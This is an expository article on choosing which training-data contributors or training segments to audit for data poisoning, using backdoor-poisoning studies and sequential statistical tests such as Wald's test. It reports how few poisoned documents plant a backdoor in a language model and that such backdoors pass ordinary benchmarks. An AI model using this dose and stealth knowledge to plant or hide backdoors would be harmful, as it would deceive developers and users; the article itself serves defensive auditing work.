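# Choosing which training data contributors or training runs to audit on a limited budget

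## Why malicious training contributions are hard to find, and what random checks achieve

Developers of large AI models produce little of their training material themselves. They collect text from the public web, buy datasets from vendors, pay annotators to write and grade examples, and sometimes spread the computation over machines that other people own. A contributor is any person, firm, website or machine that supplies this data or computation. Most contributors are honest, but a dishonest one can carry out data poisoning, which means inserting or altering training examples to change how the finished model behaves. Of these changes, security researchers study backdoors most. A backdoor is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

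A developer can guard against malicious training contributions with audits. An audit inspects one item, contributor, segment of the training run or part of the model, and gives evidence on whether it is malicious. Auditing everything is too expensive, so the developer needs an audit policy, which is a rule for what to inspect next and when to stop. The policy may include an element of chance. Tax authorities and factory inspectors have long worked on similar problems. Training data adds further difficulties because the malicious share can be extremely small and a poisoned document may look much like any other odd document. The simplest policy is to check at random, and a more complex policy is worth the extra effort only if it does better.

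### Who contributes, and what it costs to look

Web authors are the largest group and the one a developer knows least about. Even a site's owner may not have written the text on it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of developers' training text. They then simulated how developers extract and filter text, and estimated that outsiders could get their own text into about 0.13% of the crawl's documents. For comparison, all of Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training corpus.

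The usual filters are a poor substitute for an audit because they look for bad writing, and planted text can be well written. Among pages whose comments survived text extraction, 5.5% passed all the filters when Graf and colleagues had put planted text in the comments, compared with 7.2% with the original comments, so the filters removed most pages of either kind. Auditing a web page means reading it, comparing it with older copies, and judging whether any strange passage could teach a model a hidden association. That judgment takes time because the web is full of strange passages that nobody planted.

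Vendors and annotators supply much less text, mostly for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. The developer usually knows who delivered what, so an auditor can give a sample of the work to a second annotator and compare the two versions. This means paying a second wage for every item in the sample. The culprit may also be an employee, and ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* singles out this case because the damage to a business can grow so quickly. When outside machines do part of the training, the auditor has no text to read, and instead repeats a piece of the computation and compares the results. This costs roughly as much as doing that piece the first time.

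If a careful check of one document takes five minutes, checking 2,000 documents would take one reader 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. Checking a million would take the same reader about 40 years.

Ordinary tests of the finished model miss backdoors because they do not contain the trigger, although such testing would be much cheaper than auditing the training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared poisoned and clean models on standard benchmarks. At the largest size trained, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that ordinary tests also miss backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of an existing model.

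### How few poisoned documents are enough

Until recently, most work on poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models are fairly safe, because 0.1% of an enormous corpus is more text than most attackers could plant. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, using the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning up to that time. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from raw text.

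The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens, or word fragments, of text per parameter. The two smaller sizes also had runs with half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when it saw the trigger. They measured its effect by the rise in perplexity, which is high when the words of a text are improbable. A rise above 50 already meant visibly broken output.

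One hundred poisoned documents did not produce a backdoor at any model size. With 250, the backdoor worked at every size, with rises above 200 by the end of training, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's corpus and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's.

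So the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that a larger model sees more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but also learns from fewer examples. If the two effects roughly cancel, the number of poisoned examples needed should stay constant. They found the same pattern when they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model with a different backdoor, a switch from English to German, and varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%. The pattern also appeared in fine-tuning, for which developers often gather data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. In GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the language-switch backdoor to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or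 100,000.

These results are limited because the behaviours were simple, the largest model was small by commercial standards, and none of the 72 models went through the safety training that a product receives. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the German-switching models on examples that taught the opposite habit, the backdoor nearly vanished in one model and weakened considerably in the other. This is encouraging, but such training helps most when the developer already knows which habit to train away. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, wrote in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

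In 2026, Hu and colleagues tested a harder case, in which a model that operates a computer carries out a harmful action when the trigger appears. They put every model through a full course of clean later training and counted a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the action. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0% in every model they tried. With 2,500, it was 1.4% in a single run of their 4-billion-parameter model. The rate in that model rose to 92.7% for one kind of trigger and 10.5% for another only when poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, around half a million documents. The finding that 250 documents are enough therefore applies only to simple behaviours. Hu and colleagues still conclude that a filter would have to catch almost every poisoned document. Their figures support this, since cutting half a million poisoned documents to 2,500 means catching 99.5% of them.

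*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found across 161 fine-tuning runs that the number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor took hold, regardless of their share of the training data, and that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that the larger of two base models needed fewer poisoned examples than the smaller one.

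The poisoned share does matter if the attacker wants to cause general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures this damage as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text and finds that it grows with the poisoned share roughly as a power law. An attacker who wants to make a large model worse at everything therefore has to plant a lot of material, which random checks find easily. Backdoors are harder for an auditor to find because their poisoned share can shrink as the corpus grows.

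### Four reasons to audit

A developer also has to decide what the audits are for, since a policy that serves one purpose well can be useless for another.

The most modest goal is to find one culprit. A single confirmed case shows that an attack is under way and gives investigators a pattern they can use to search the rest of the corpus automatically. The relevant measure for this goal is the probability of finding at least one culprit.

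Finding every malicious contribution is much harder, and cleaning the data may require finding nearly all of them. In the pretraining runs above, the attack succeeded with 250 malicious documents and failed with 100. A developer who removes 50 of the 250 still has 200 in the corpus, and nobody tested that number in those runs.

Other audits estimate the base rate, the share of contributors that are malicious. This requires a sample in which every contributor has a known chance of selection. An auditor who picks the most suspicious contributors may catch more malicious ones, but will learn little about how common they are among the rest. Henderson and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, studied the same conflict at the US Internal Revenue Service. The agency wants audits that recover unpaid tax, but it also needs an accurate estimate of non-compliance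 among all taxpayers to make policy. It used separate procedures for the two, and Henderson and colleagues tested whether one algorithm could do both. The approaches that focused most on revenue tended to select fewer returns that needed no correction, but an estimate for the whole population needs those returns too.

The last purpose is deterrence. An audit can deter contributors even if it finds nothing, provided they expect it and fear the consequences. ITPro recommends careful records of data sources as a strong deterrent but offers no measurement of the effect. Such records can tie a poisoned document to a vendor or an annotator, but they do little against an anonymous commenter on a third-party website.

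### The running example

Suppose 1,000 contributors each supply 1,000 documents, for a total of one million. Five of the contributors are malicious, so the base rate π is 0.5%. Each of the five hides 50 poisoned documents among 950 clean ones, so 250 documents, or 0.025% of the corpus, are poisoned. The developer can pay for 2,000 document checks and does not know how many contributors are malicious or which ones. Assume for now that checks are always accurate.

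Suppose the developer draws documents at random from the whole corpus. Write p for the share of poisoned documents. One random document is honest with probability 1 − p. If the auditor puts each document back before drawing the next, the draws are independent and n of them are all honest with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one find is what remains:

$$P(\text{at least one find}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

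Real auditors do not read the same document twice. Let the corpus hold N documents, K of them poisoned. The first draw is honest with probability (N − K)/N, the second with probability (N − K − 1)/(N − 1), and so on, because each honest document leaves the pile once somebody has read it. Multiplying the n fractions gives

$$P(\text{at least one find}) = 1-\frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

where $\binom{N}{n}$ is the number of ways to choose n documents out of N. With N = 1,000,000, K = 250 and n = 2,000, both formulas give 39.4%. The difference becomes noticeable only when the sample is a sizeable part of the pile.

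When p is tiny, the chance of finding a poisoned document depends almost entirely on np, the average number of poisoned documents in the sample. Here np is 0.5. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires an np of about 3, which takes nearly 12,000 checks, six times the budget.

Random checks are much less effective on a real pretraining corpus. If all documents in the 13-billion-parameter runs of Souly and colleagues were as long as the poisoned ones, the corpus held about 155 million documents. Two thousand random checks would then find one of the 250 poisoned documents about 0.3% of the time, and getting back to 39% would take some 310,000 checks. Because the number of poisoned documents the attack needs stays constant as the corpus grows, each doubling of the corpus doubles the number of checks the auditor needs without adding to the attacker's work.

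With the harder target studied by Hu and colleagues, the auditor has better odds only at the high dose of poison. If we treat shares of tokens as shares of documents, 2,000 random checks have an 86% chance of finding at least one poisoned document when poison makes up 0.1% of the corpus. The chance falls to 1% when poison makes up 0.0005%, as in the run with 2,500 poisoned documents.

### Breadth against depth

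The developer can divide the checks by contributor instead of sampling from the whole corpus. It can spread them evenly, at two documents per contributor, or concentrate them on a few contributors and examine those thoroughly.

The concentrated plan checks 59 documents from each contributor it audits. Of a malicious contributor's documents, 5% are poisoned, so 59 checks find at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^59, or just over 95%. An auditor who finds none can be fairly comfortable about that contributor. The budget covers 33 contributors (33 × 59 = 1,947), and 33 chosen at random out of 1,000 include at least one of the five malicious ones only 15.5% of the time. Allowing for the small chance that the checks miss a malicious contributor's poisoned documents, the plan succeeds in about 15% of cases.

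Two checks per contributor look hopelessly thin by comparison. Each malicious contributor escapes with probability 0.95², about 90%. All five have to escape, however, for the auditor to come away with nothing, and 0.95^10 is about 60%. The thin plan finds at least one poisoned document 40% of the time. The plans in between fall in order:

| Checks per contributor | Contributors covered | Chance of at least one find |
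|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 40% |
| 4 | 500 | 39% |
| 10 | 200 | 34% |
| 20 | 100 | 28% |
| 59 | 33 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% |

Every plan in this table finds the same number of poisoned documents on average, about half a document. The plans differ in how those documents are spread across contributors. When the deep plan audits a malicious contributor, it finds about three poisoned documents, and the second and third add nothing if one is enough to convict. The broad plan seldom finds two from the same contributor. The first check on a malicious contributor has a 5% chance of exposing it. The 59th helps only if the previous 58 all missed, so the chance that it is the check that exposes the contributor is about 0.26%. Checking a new contributor is therefore almost always a better use of the budget.

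The argument's most fragile assumption may be that switching to a new contributor takes no extra work. If getting access and learning what normal work looks like in that contributor's field takes as much work as ten document checks, the budget covers only 166 contributors at two documents each, and the chance of finding a malicious contribution drops to about 8%. The best plan under those conditions checks 17 documents from each of 74 contributors and succeeds about 20% of the time. The extra work is probably near zero for anonymous web pages, but it may well exceed ten checks for vendors with contracts and confidential data.

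Spreading checks across many contributors also works better only when the goal is to find one culprit. Two checks per contributor have about a nine-in-a-million chance of exposing all five culprits, and a 0.8% chance of exposing at least three, which would leave at most 100 poisoned documents. Giving every contributor the full 59 checks would take 59,000 checks, about thirty times the budget, though a test that stops early on contributors who look honest can reduce that number.

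### Reading a clean result

The developer therefore spends the whole budget and finds nothing six times out of ten. Finding nothing is only slightly reassuring.

The standard way to express how little is an upper confidence bound: the largest poisoned share that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

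With n = 2,000 the bound is 0.15%, so a clean result means that the million documents probably include no more than 1,500 poisoned ones. The example has 250, which was enough to plant a simple backdoor. To lower the bound to 100 documents, the dose that failed in the experiments, the developer would need about 30,000 checks that all find nothing.

The bound means that if more than 0.15% of the documents were poisoned, the chance that all 2,000 checked documents would be clean is less than one in twenty. It does not mean that the poisoned share is below 0.15% with probability 95%, which would require a prior estimate of how likely an attack was. The same bound holds when the 2,000 documents include two from each contributor, because spreading the checks evenly can only raise the chance of finding a poisoned document for a given overall share.

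The broad plan reveals almost nothing about individual contributors. If two documents sampled from a contributor's 1,000 are clean, the developer can conclude, at the same 95% confidence level, only that fewer than 78% of the 1,000 are poisoned. Given the base rate, the probability that this contributor is malicious falls only from 0.5% to 0.45%. A developer who certifies vendors as clean from such a sample misleads anyone who relies on the certification, which may include the vendors' other customers.

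### When checks make mistakes

So far we have assumed that checks never err, but real checks miss some poisoned documents and flag some honest ones, which we call false flags. Suppose a check flags 90% of poisoned documents and 1% of honest ones. These rates are good by the standards of human judgement, and many people would expect a flagged document to have about a 90% chance of being poisoned.

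Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a very different answer. Let s be the chance that a check flags a poisoned document and f the chance that it flags an honest one. Among all documents, a share ps is both poisoned and flagged, and a share (1 − p)f is honest and flagged. The probability that a flagged document is poisoned is the first as a fraction of the two together:

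$$P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{p\,s}{p\,s+(1-p)\,f}$$

With p = 0.00025, s = 0.9 and f = 0.01, this comes to 2.2%. In 2,000 checks, an auditor would examine an average of about 1,999.5 honest documents and 0.5 poisoned ones. The honest documents would produce about 20 flags and the poisoned ones 0.45. Roughly 44 of every 45 flagged documents would be honest, because honest documents are so much more common. For most flags to be correct, the false-flag rate would have to fall below about one in 4,400.

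If the check misses one poisoned document in ten, the chance that two checks per contributor flag at least one poisoned document falls only from 40% to 37%. False flags do more damage, because the auditor no longer knows which flag is real, or whether any of them are. A corpus with no poison would produce 20 flags on average, typically varying by four or five either way. The poisoned corpus would average 20.4, a difference too small to detect. The same problem ruins an estimate of the poisoned share. One can subtract the expected false flags and scale up the rest, but the standard error of the result is about 0.25%, ten times the share that the developer is trying to measure.

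A flag on a document is also weak evidence that its contributor is malicious. Checks flag 5.45% of a malicious contributor's documents, compared with 1% of an honest contributor's. Only 5% of the malicious contributor's documents are poisoned, and checks flag nearly all of those but few of the rest. One flag therefore raises the probability that a contributor is malicious from 0.5% to 2.7%, and two flags in two checks raise it to 13%. A developer who dropped every contributor after one flag would lose about 20 honest ones in every 2,000 checks, and more often than not would keep all five malicious ones.

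This makes it somewhat more worthwhile again to check each contributor in depth. Over 59 documents, an honest contributor collects 0.6 flags on average and a malicious one 3.2, which is enough of a difference for an auditor to begin telling them apart. Rechecking only the flagged documents uses less of the budget, with twenty rechecks taking 1% of it. If the second check errs independently of the first, a document that draws two flags has about a 67% probability of being poisoned, and a third flag raises that above 99%. But an honest document usually draws a flag because something about it is peculiar, such as a garbled translation or a page of machine codes, and it will seem just as peculiar to a second reader with the same instructions. The second check therefore has to be of a different kind, such as tracing where the document came from, which usually uses more of the budget.

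## Sequential tests that drop honest contributors early

Every plan in the comparison of breadth and depth fixed the number of checks per contributor in advance, which wastes work when checks can err. A contributor with five flags in its first 20 documents already looks malicious, but an auditor following a 59-check plan still reads the other 39. A sequential test lets the auditor decide after each check whether to stop or continue.

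Statisticians have worked out how much an auditor searching many contributors saves by dropping honest ones early. Their proofs assume that each contributor behaves the same way throughout, so they do not cover contributors who turn malicious after the auditor clears them.

### Wald's test for a single contributor

Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945. It compares two exact hypotheses about one source of data. In the running example where checks can make mistakes, the honest hypothesis P0 is that a check flags 1% of the contributor's documents, and the malicious hypothesis P1 is that it flags 5.45%.

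The auditor keeps one running number, the likelihood ratio Λ. It measures how many times more probable the results so far are if the contributor is malicious than if it is honest. Λ starts at 1, and each result y multiplies it by P1(y)/P0(y):

$$\Lambda_n=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{P_1(y_j)}{P_0(y_j)}$$

A flag multiplies Λ by 0.0545/0.01 = 5.45, while an unflagged document multiplies it by 0.9455/0.99, or about 0.955. It therefore takes 37 unflagged documents to cancel the evidence from one flag.

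Before starting, the auditor sets an upper threshold γ_U and a lower threshold γ_L. When Λ reaches γ_U, the auditor declares the contributor malicious. When Λ falls to γ_L, the auditor declares it honest. In between, the auditor checks another document. If α is the acceptable chance of accusing an honest contributor and β the acceptable chance of missing a malicious one, Wald's approximations for the thresholds are

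$$\gamma_U\approx\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},\qquad \gamma_L\approx\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With error rates of α = 0.1% and β = 5%, the thresholds are 950 and 0.05. A contributor is cleared if the first 66 checked documents are all clean, which happens for just over half of honest contributors. Each flag adds 37 to the number of clean documents required. A conviction takes at least five flags, for example five in the first 40 documents. An honest contributor needs about 105 checks on average. A test with a fixed number of checks needs 285 per contributor, with a conviction at ten flags, to match both error rates.

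### A series of tests

Often the auditor wants just one confirmed culprit among many candidates. Malloy, Tang and Nowak (2012), in *The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations*, studied this search for an unlimited supply of "populations", each of which is of the rare kind with probability π. Here the populations are contributors and the samples are document checks. Wald's test needs the fewest samples on average for given error rates, so they ran it on one contributor after another:

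1. Take a new contributor and set Λ to 1.
2. Check one of its documents and multiply Λ by P1(y)/P0(y).
3. If Λ is at or below γ_L, drop the contributor and go back to step 1.
4. If Λ is at or above γ_U, accuse the contributor and end the search.
5. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The upper threshold is

$$\gamma_U=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi\,\delta}$$

Before any check, the odds that a contributor is malicious are π to 1 − π. Multiplying these odds by γ_U gives 1/δ, so the test accuses a contributor only when the odds of guilt are at least 1/δ to 1. The probability that an accusation is wrong is therefore at most δ/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.1, the odds must be at least ten to one, and the error probability is at most about 9%.

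More surprisingly, the best lower threshold is 1, which means dropping a contributor as soon as the evidence leans slightly towards honesty. Because new contributors are always available, checking one of them is better than rechecking someone who already looks more likely to be honest. Malloy and colleagues set the threshold strictly below 1 in their main theorem only to simplify the proof.

An auditor seldom knows the true base rate π, but the procedure still works fairly well with a rough guess. Guessing twice the true rate roughly doubles the chance of a wrong accusation. Guessing half of it halves that chance and adds little work, so Malloy and colleagues advise guessing low.

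### Why no search can be much cheaper

The central result is a lower bound. Any method that finds a rare case reliably needs, on average, on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\pi\,D(P_0\|P_1)}$$

samples. D(P0||P1) is the KL divergence, the average evidence that one check of an honest contributor gives against the malicious hypothesis. The bound holds when this is below 1, as it nearly always will be in an audit of documents. If a single check were enough to settle each case, the search would still take about 1/π samples, because the auditor has to look at every contributor at least once.

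A rough version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose the auditor misses a malicious contributor with probability β and almost never accuses an honest one. The search then runs through about 1/(π(1 − β)) contributors before one conviction, and nearly all of them are honest. To clear an honest one, Λ has to fall from 1 to about β. Its logarithm falls by D(P0||P1) per check on average, so this takes log(1/β)/D(P0||P1) checks. Multiplying the two gives

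$$E[N]\approx\frac{1}{\pi\,D(P_0\|P_1)}\cdot\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{1-\beta}$$

where N is the total number of checks and the logarithm is natural. The second fraction is always above 1 and approaches 1 only as β does. So the cheapest search is one that lets most culprits slip past and relies on meeting another. At β = 5% the fraction is 3.15, which means that an auditor who tests each contributor thoroughly enough to catch 95% of culprits does about three times the necessary work per culprit found. This is the earlier preference for breadth over depth again, now with checks that make mistakes.

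Malloy and colleagues also proved that the series of tests comes within a constant factor of the bound:

$$E[N]\le C_1\,\pi^{-1}+\frac{1}{D(P_1\|P_0)}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi\delta}+C_2$$

C1 and C2 depend on the two flag rates but not on π or δ. The first term is the work of finding a suspect, which doubles whenever the base rate halves. The second is the work of confirming one, which barely grows as culprits become rarer because it contains π only inside a logarithm. The auditor has to search everybody but confirm only the few who aren't dropped, so raising confidence in the accusation from 90% to 99.9% takes little extra work, all of it on one contributor.

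A non-adaptive plan, which gives each contributor the same number of checks, loses this advantage. The auditor will meet around 1/π honest contributors before a culprit, so the false-accusation rate per contributor has to be well below π. Under a fixed plan, every contributor has to receive enough checks to support that level of certainty, including the obviously honest ones. The cost is a further factor of about log(1/π), as Malloy and colleagues proved with a separate lower bound:

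$$E[N]\ge\frac{\log\frac{1}{2\delta\pi}-1}{\pi\,(1+\delta)\,D(P_1\|P_0)}$$

### The biased coins

In the paper's coin example, these formulas reduce to keeping a score. Most coins in a bag land heads with probability 1/2 − b, and a rare few with probability 1/2 + b. Each head counts as much for guilt as each tail counts against it, so the score starts at zero, goes up one for heads and goes down one for tails. If it falls below zero, even on the first flip, the auditor discards the coin and takes a new one. If it reaches a set height, the auditor stops and accuses the coin.

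Take b = 0.1, so that ordinary coins land heads 40% of the time and rare ones 60%. The score of an ordinary coin drifts down by 0.2 per flip, and the coin lasts five flips on average. A rare coin has only a one-in-three chance of never falling below zero. The searcher therefore has to meet three rare coins on average, which means going through 3/π coins at five flips each, or 15/π flips. The general formula for small π is

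$$E[N]\approx\frac{1}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1+2b}{8b^2}$$

If one coin in a thousand is rare, the search takes about 15,000 flips. Confirmation at δ = 0.01 needs a score of 29, which a rare coin reaches in about 145 flips, less than 1% of the total. In simulations with these values of π and δ, the procedure used about as many flips as the formula predicts, across a range of biases.

Chandrasekaran and Karp (2012) had studied the same problem earlier, in *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips*. They proved that the best strategy is to always toss the coin with the highest current likelihood ratio. Their estimate of the number of tosses had a leading constant 32 times as large as that of Malloy and colleagues, but their rule has an advantage when the number of coins is limited, because it lets the searcher return to a coin tossed earlier.

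### The running example

In the running example π is 0.005, and the two flag rates give D(P0||P1) = 0.0286 and D(P1||P0) = 0.0489. Allow a 9% chance that the accusation is wrong, which corresponds to δ = 0.1. With D₀ short for D(P0||P1) and D₁ for D(P1||P0), the full lower bound for any method is

$$E[N]\ge\frac{(1-\pi)(1-\delta)^2}{\pi\,(1+\delta)\,D_0}+\frac{1-\delta D_1/D_0}{(1+\delta)\,D_1}\,\log\frac{1}{2\pi\delta}-\frac{1}{D_1}$$

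The first term is 5,128 checks for finding a culprit, the second adds 106 for confirming one, and the last subtracts 20, for a total of about 5,200. Non-adaptive plans need at least about 22,000.

Setting the lower threshold at 1 gives a simple series of tests that shows how close an auditor can get to these bounds. The auditor checks one document and moves on if it is clean. Only one honest contributor in a hundred is flagged, and the follow-up takes about 60 checks, so honest contributors average 1.6 checks each. A malicious contributor passes its first check 94.55% of the time and is convicted on only about one visit in 22, but the whole search still takes only about 7,000 checks.

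| Search for one culprit | Average number of checks |
|---|---|
| Checks never err, one flag convicts | 4,000 |
| Lower bound for any method, erring checks | 5,200 |
| Series of sequential tests, erring checks | about 7,000 |
| Lower bound for non-adaptive plans, erring checks | 22,000 |
| 120 checks per contributor, seven flags convict | about 46,000 |

The fixed plan in the bottom row meets the same limit on wrong accusations but takes more than six times as many checks as the series of tests.

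All of the rows assume an infinite population in which each contributor is independently malicious with probability 0.5%. The series of tests would examine more than 4,000 contributors on average, but the developer has only 1,000, so the auditor runs out of new ones well before the expected end of the search. Once every contributor has been examined, Chandrasekaran and Karp's rule is to return to whichever has the highest likelihood ratio, which in practice means going through the list again.

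The bounds are also averages, so some searches find a culprit within the budget of 2,000 checks. A developer who runs the series of tests until the checks run out correctly accuses a culprit about a quarter of the time. That is lower than the 37% chance of flagging at least one poisoned document with two checks per contributor. But that plan mixed the real flag with 20 false ones, while an accusation here is at least 91% likely to be right.

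The model assumes, too pessimistically, that flagged documents are never rechecked by a different method. If that method's errors were independent and occurred at the same rates, an auditor who convicts after three flags on one document would need only about 5,500 checks on average. Where such a method exists, using it would probably help more than any refinement of the thresholds.

### When the malicious flag rate is unknown

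Wald's test requires the auditor to know both flag rates. The auditor can easily estimate the honest rate by running checks on material from trusted sources. The malicious rate depends on how much poison the attacker planted and how well they hid it, and nobody on the developer's side knows either.

Malloy and colleagues propose sequential thresholding for this situation. In round one the auditor takes one sample from a contributor and compares it with a threshold. If the contributor passes, round two takes two new samples, round three takes three more, and so on. The auditor sets each threshold so that an honest contributor has an even chance of passing. Anyone who falls below a threshold is out, and anyone who survives the last round stands accused. The number of rounds is

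$$k_{\max}=2\log_2\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

rounded to a whole number. For π = 0.005 that is about 16 rounds. An honest contributor passes all of them with probability 1/2^16, or one in 65,536, and uses four samples on average before dropping out.

The thresholds depend only on how honest contributors behave. The auditor needs to know the direction in which a malicious contributor would differ, such as more flags, but not by how much. As π shrinks, the expected number of samples stays within a constant factor of 1/π, as it does for the series of Wald tests. The constant is larger, partly because each round ignores the samples from earlier rounds. Astronomers searching for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations use a closely related method: they test a frequency against a threshold up to five times and move on at the first failure.

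The method fits graded scores better than rare yes-or-no flags, because it needs a threshold that drops half of honest contributors each round. If a check flags 1% of honest documents, no threshold on a single check can do this, since 99 in 100 honest contributors have no flag. The auditor could check 69 documents per contributor in the first round, so that about half of honest contributors have at least one flag, but that gives up the short first round that kept the number of checks low. The auditor could instead set a stricter threshold that keeps fewer than half. Malloy and colleagues allow this in practice, although they proved their theorem for one half.

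Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016), in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, took away the rest of the auditor's knowledge. They call the puzzle the most biased coin problem, and one of their motivating uses is close to this subject: finding good workers on a crowdsourcing marketplace by giving them tasks. Let Δ be the difference between the two flag rates and δ the allowed chance of failing to return a true culprit. Up to constant factors, the expected number of checks is:

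| What the auditor knows | Expected checks, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Both flag rates and π, same number of checks for everyone | $\frac{\log(1/(\pi\delta))}{\pi\Delta^2}$ |
| Both flag rates and π, sequential | $\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\pi}+\log\frac{1}{\pi\delta}\right)$ |
| Only π, sequential | $\frac{\log(\log(1/\Delta^2)/\delta)}{\pi\Delta^2}$ |
| Only the flag rates, sequential | $\frac{\log(\log(1/\pi)/\delta)}{\pi\Delta^2}$ |
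| Nothing, sequential | $\frac{\log\frac{1}{\pi\Delta^2}\,\log\left(\log\frac{1}{\pi\Delta^2}/\delta\right)}{\pi\Delta^2}$ |

Not knowing Δ or π increases the effort an auditor needs by only logarithmic factors. When only Δ is unknown, the auditor searches as if the gap were 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, until a search finds someone. Each search has a smaller error allowance than the last, so that the allowances add up to no more than δ. Each halving of the gap quadruples the effort, so the last search accounts for most of the total. When π is unknown too, the auditor fixes a total effort and spreads it over pairs of guesses for π and Δ, from "very rare but obvious" to "common but subtle", then doubles the effort and repeats.

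The formulas in this table cover any score between 0 and 1, but they are far too conservative to use for the running example, where flags are rare. In that example, 1/(πΔ²) is about 101,000, whereas 1/(πD(P0||P1)) is about 7,000.

Not knowing the flag rates hurts fixed plans much more than sequential ones. Jamieson and colleagues show that when the rates are unknown and close together, a plan that gives everyone the same small number of checks needs a number of contributors that grows with the square of 1/(πΔ²). Suppose the auditor checks one document per contributor and 1.02% are flagged. It could be that 0.5% of contributors are malicious and the honest flag rate is 1%, or that everyone is honest and the flag rate is 1.02%. However many contributors there are, the auditor can distinguish these cases only by checking the same contributors repeatedly to see whether the flags cluster.

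All of these searches assume that a culprit exists, a weakness that matters more to a developer than the logarithms. If nobody is malicious, a method that satisfies the guarantee of Jamieson and colleagues has to keep searching forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The series of Wald tests is worse, because its thresholds stay fixed while the supply of contributors is endless, so it eventually accuses somebody innocent. An auditor who uses either method needs a budget at which to stop, and stopping there proves little about whether any contributor is malicious.

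### Finding more than one culprit

Cleaning a dataset means finding nearly all the culprits. In reviewing earlier work, Tajer and Poor (2011) explain in *Quick Search for Rare Events* that the best approach in that case is to run a separate Wald test on every contributor. The auditor no longer saves effort by skipping most culprits, because the auditor now has to reach a decision on every contributor.

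With the thresholds of 950 and 0.05 from above, the running example needs about 105,000 checks. On average, the auditor would catch 4.75 of the five culprits and accuse one innocent contributor. A fixed plan with the same error rates needs 285,000 checks. Sequential testing saves more than 60% of the checks, but the total is still over fifty times the budget.

Even this saving depends on the checks being imperfect. If checks never erred, an honest contributor would never be flagged, and the auditor would still need all 59 checks of the earlier deep plan to clear it. Stopping early would save work only on the five culprits, whom the auditor could convict at the first flag. Any larger saving would mean accepting more misses.

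Tajer and Poor study the intermediate goal of finding some of the rare cases under a hard budget. The theorems above limit the average number of checks, but a developer with money for 2,000 checks cannot exceed that number on one search and make up for it by using fewer on the next. In their procedure, the auditor samples every contributor, discards a fixed share who look least suspicious, samples the rest again, and repeats. If each of K rounds keeps a share a of the remaining contributors, the procedure needs roughly 1/a^K times fewer samples than a non-adaptive one for the same reliability. Halving the pool three times would reduce the number of samples by a factor of about eight.

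That result holds only for a very large number of sources whose measurements follow a bell curve, and only when the rare cases differ enough from the rest. Document flags are too sparse for the result to apply. If the developer made one check per contributor and then dropped 500 of those without a flag, each culprit would have a 48% chance of being dropped, compared with 50% if the developer dropped half of all contributors at random. The method would suit scores that are informative about every contributor from the first check.

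Sometimes the developer knows that there is exactly one culprit, for example when an investigation has traced a backdoor to one of a dozen vendors without showing which. *Active Anomaly Detection in Heterogeneous Processes* (Huang, Cohen and Zhao, 2017) covers this case when the auditor can check only some vendors at a time and checks may be more informative for some vendors than for others. The auditor keeps a running log-likelihood ratio for each vendor and chooses the next check that is likely to widen the gap between the leading suspect and the runner-up fastest. The auditor stops when that gap is large enough.

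With twelve vendors and the flag rates used here, that means checking the leader. If the leader is guilty, each check on it widens the gap by 0.049 on average. Checking the runner-up widens it by only about 0.003, because when one rival's ratio falls, another rival becomes the runner-up, so the auditor has to lower the ratios of all eleven. If the leader is innocent, its ratio soon falls and another vendor takes the lead.

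### Evidence that holds whenever the auditor stops

Real audits rarely follow a stopping rule from start to finish. A manager may cut the budget, or an auditor may see something odd and keep going for another week. The usual p-value, which is the chance of results at least as extreme as those observed if everybody is honest, assumes a sample size set in advance. An auditor who recomputes it after every check and stops when it is small enough is certain to eventually get a "significant" result against an honest contributor.

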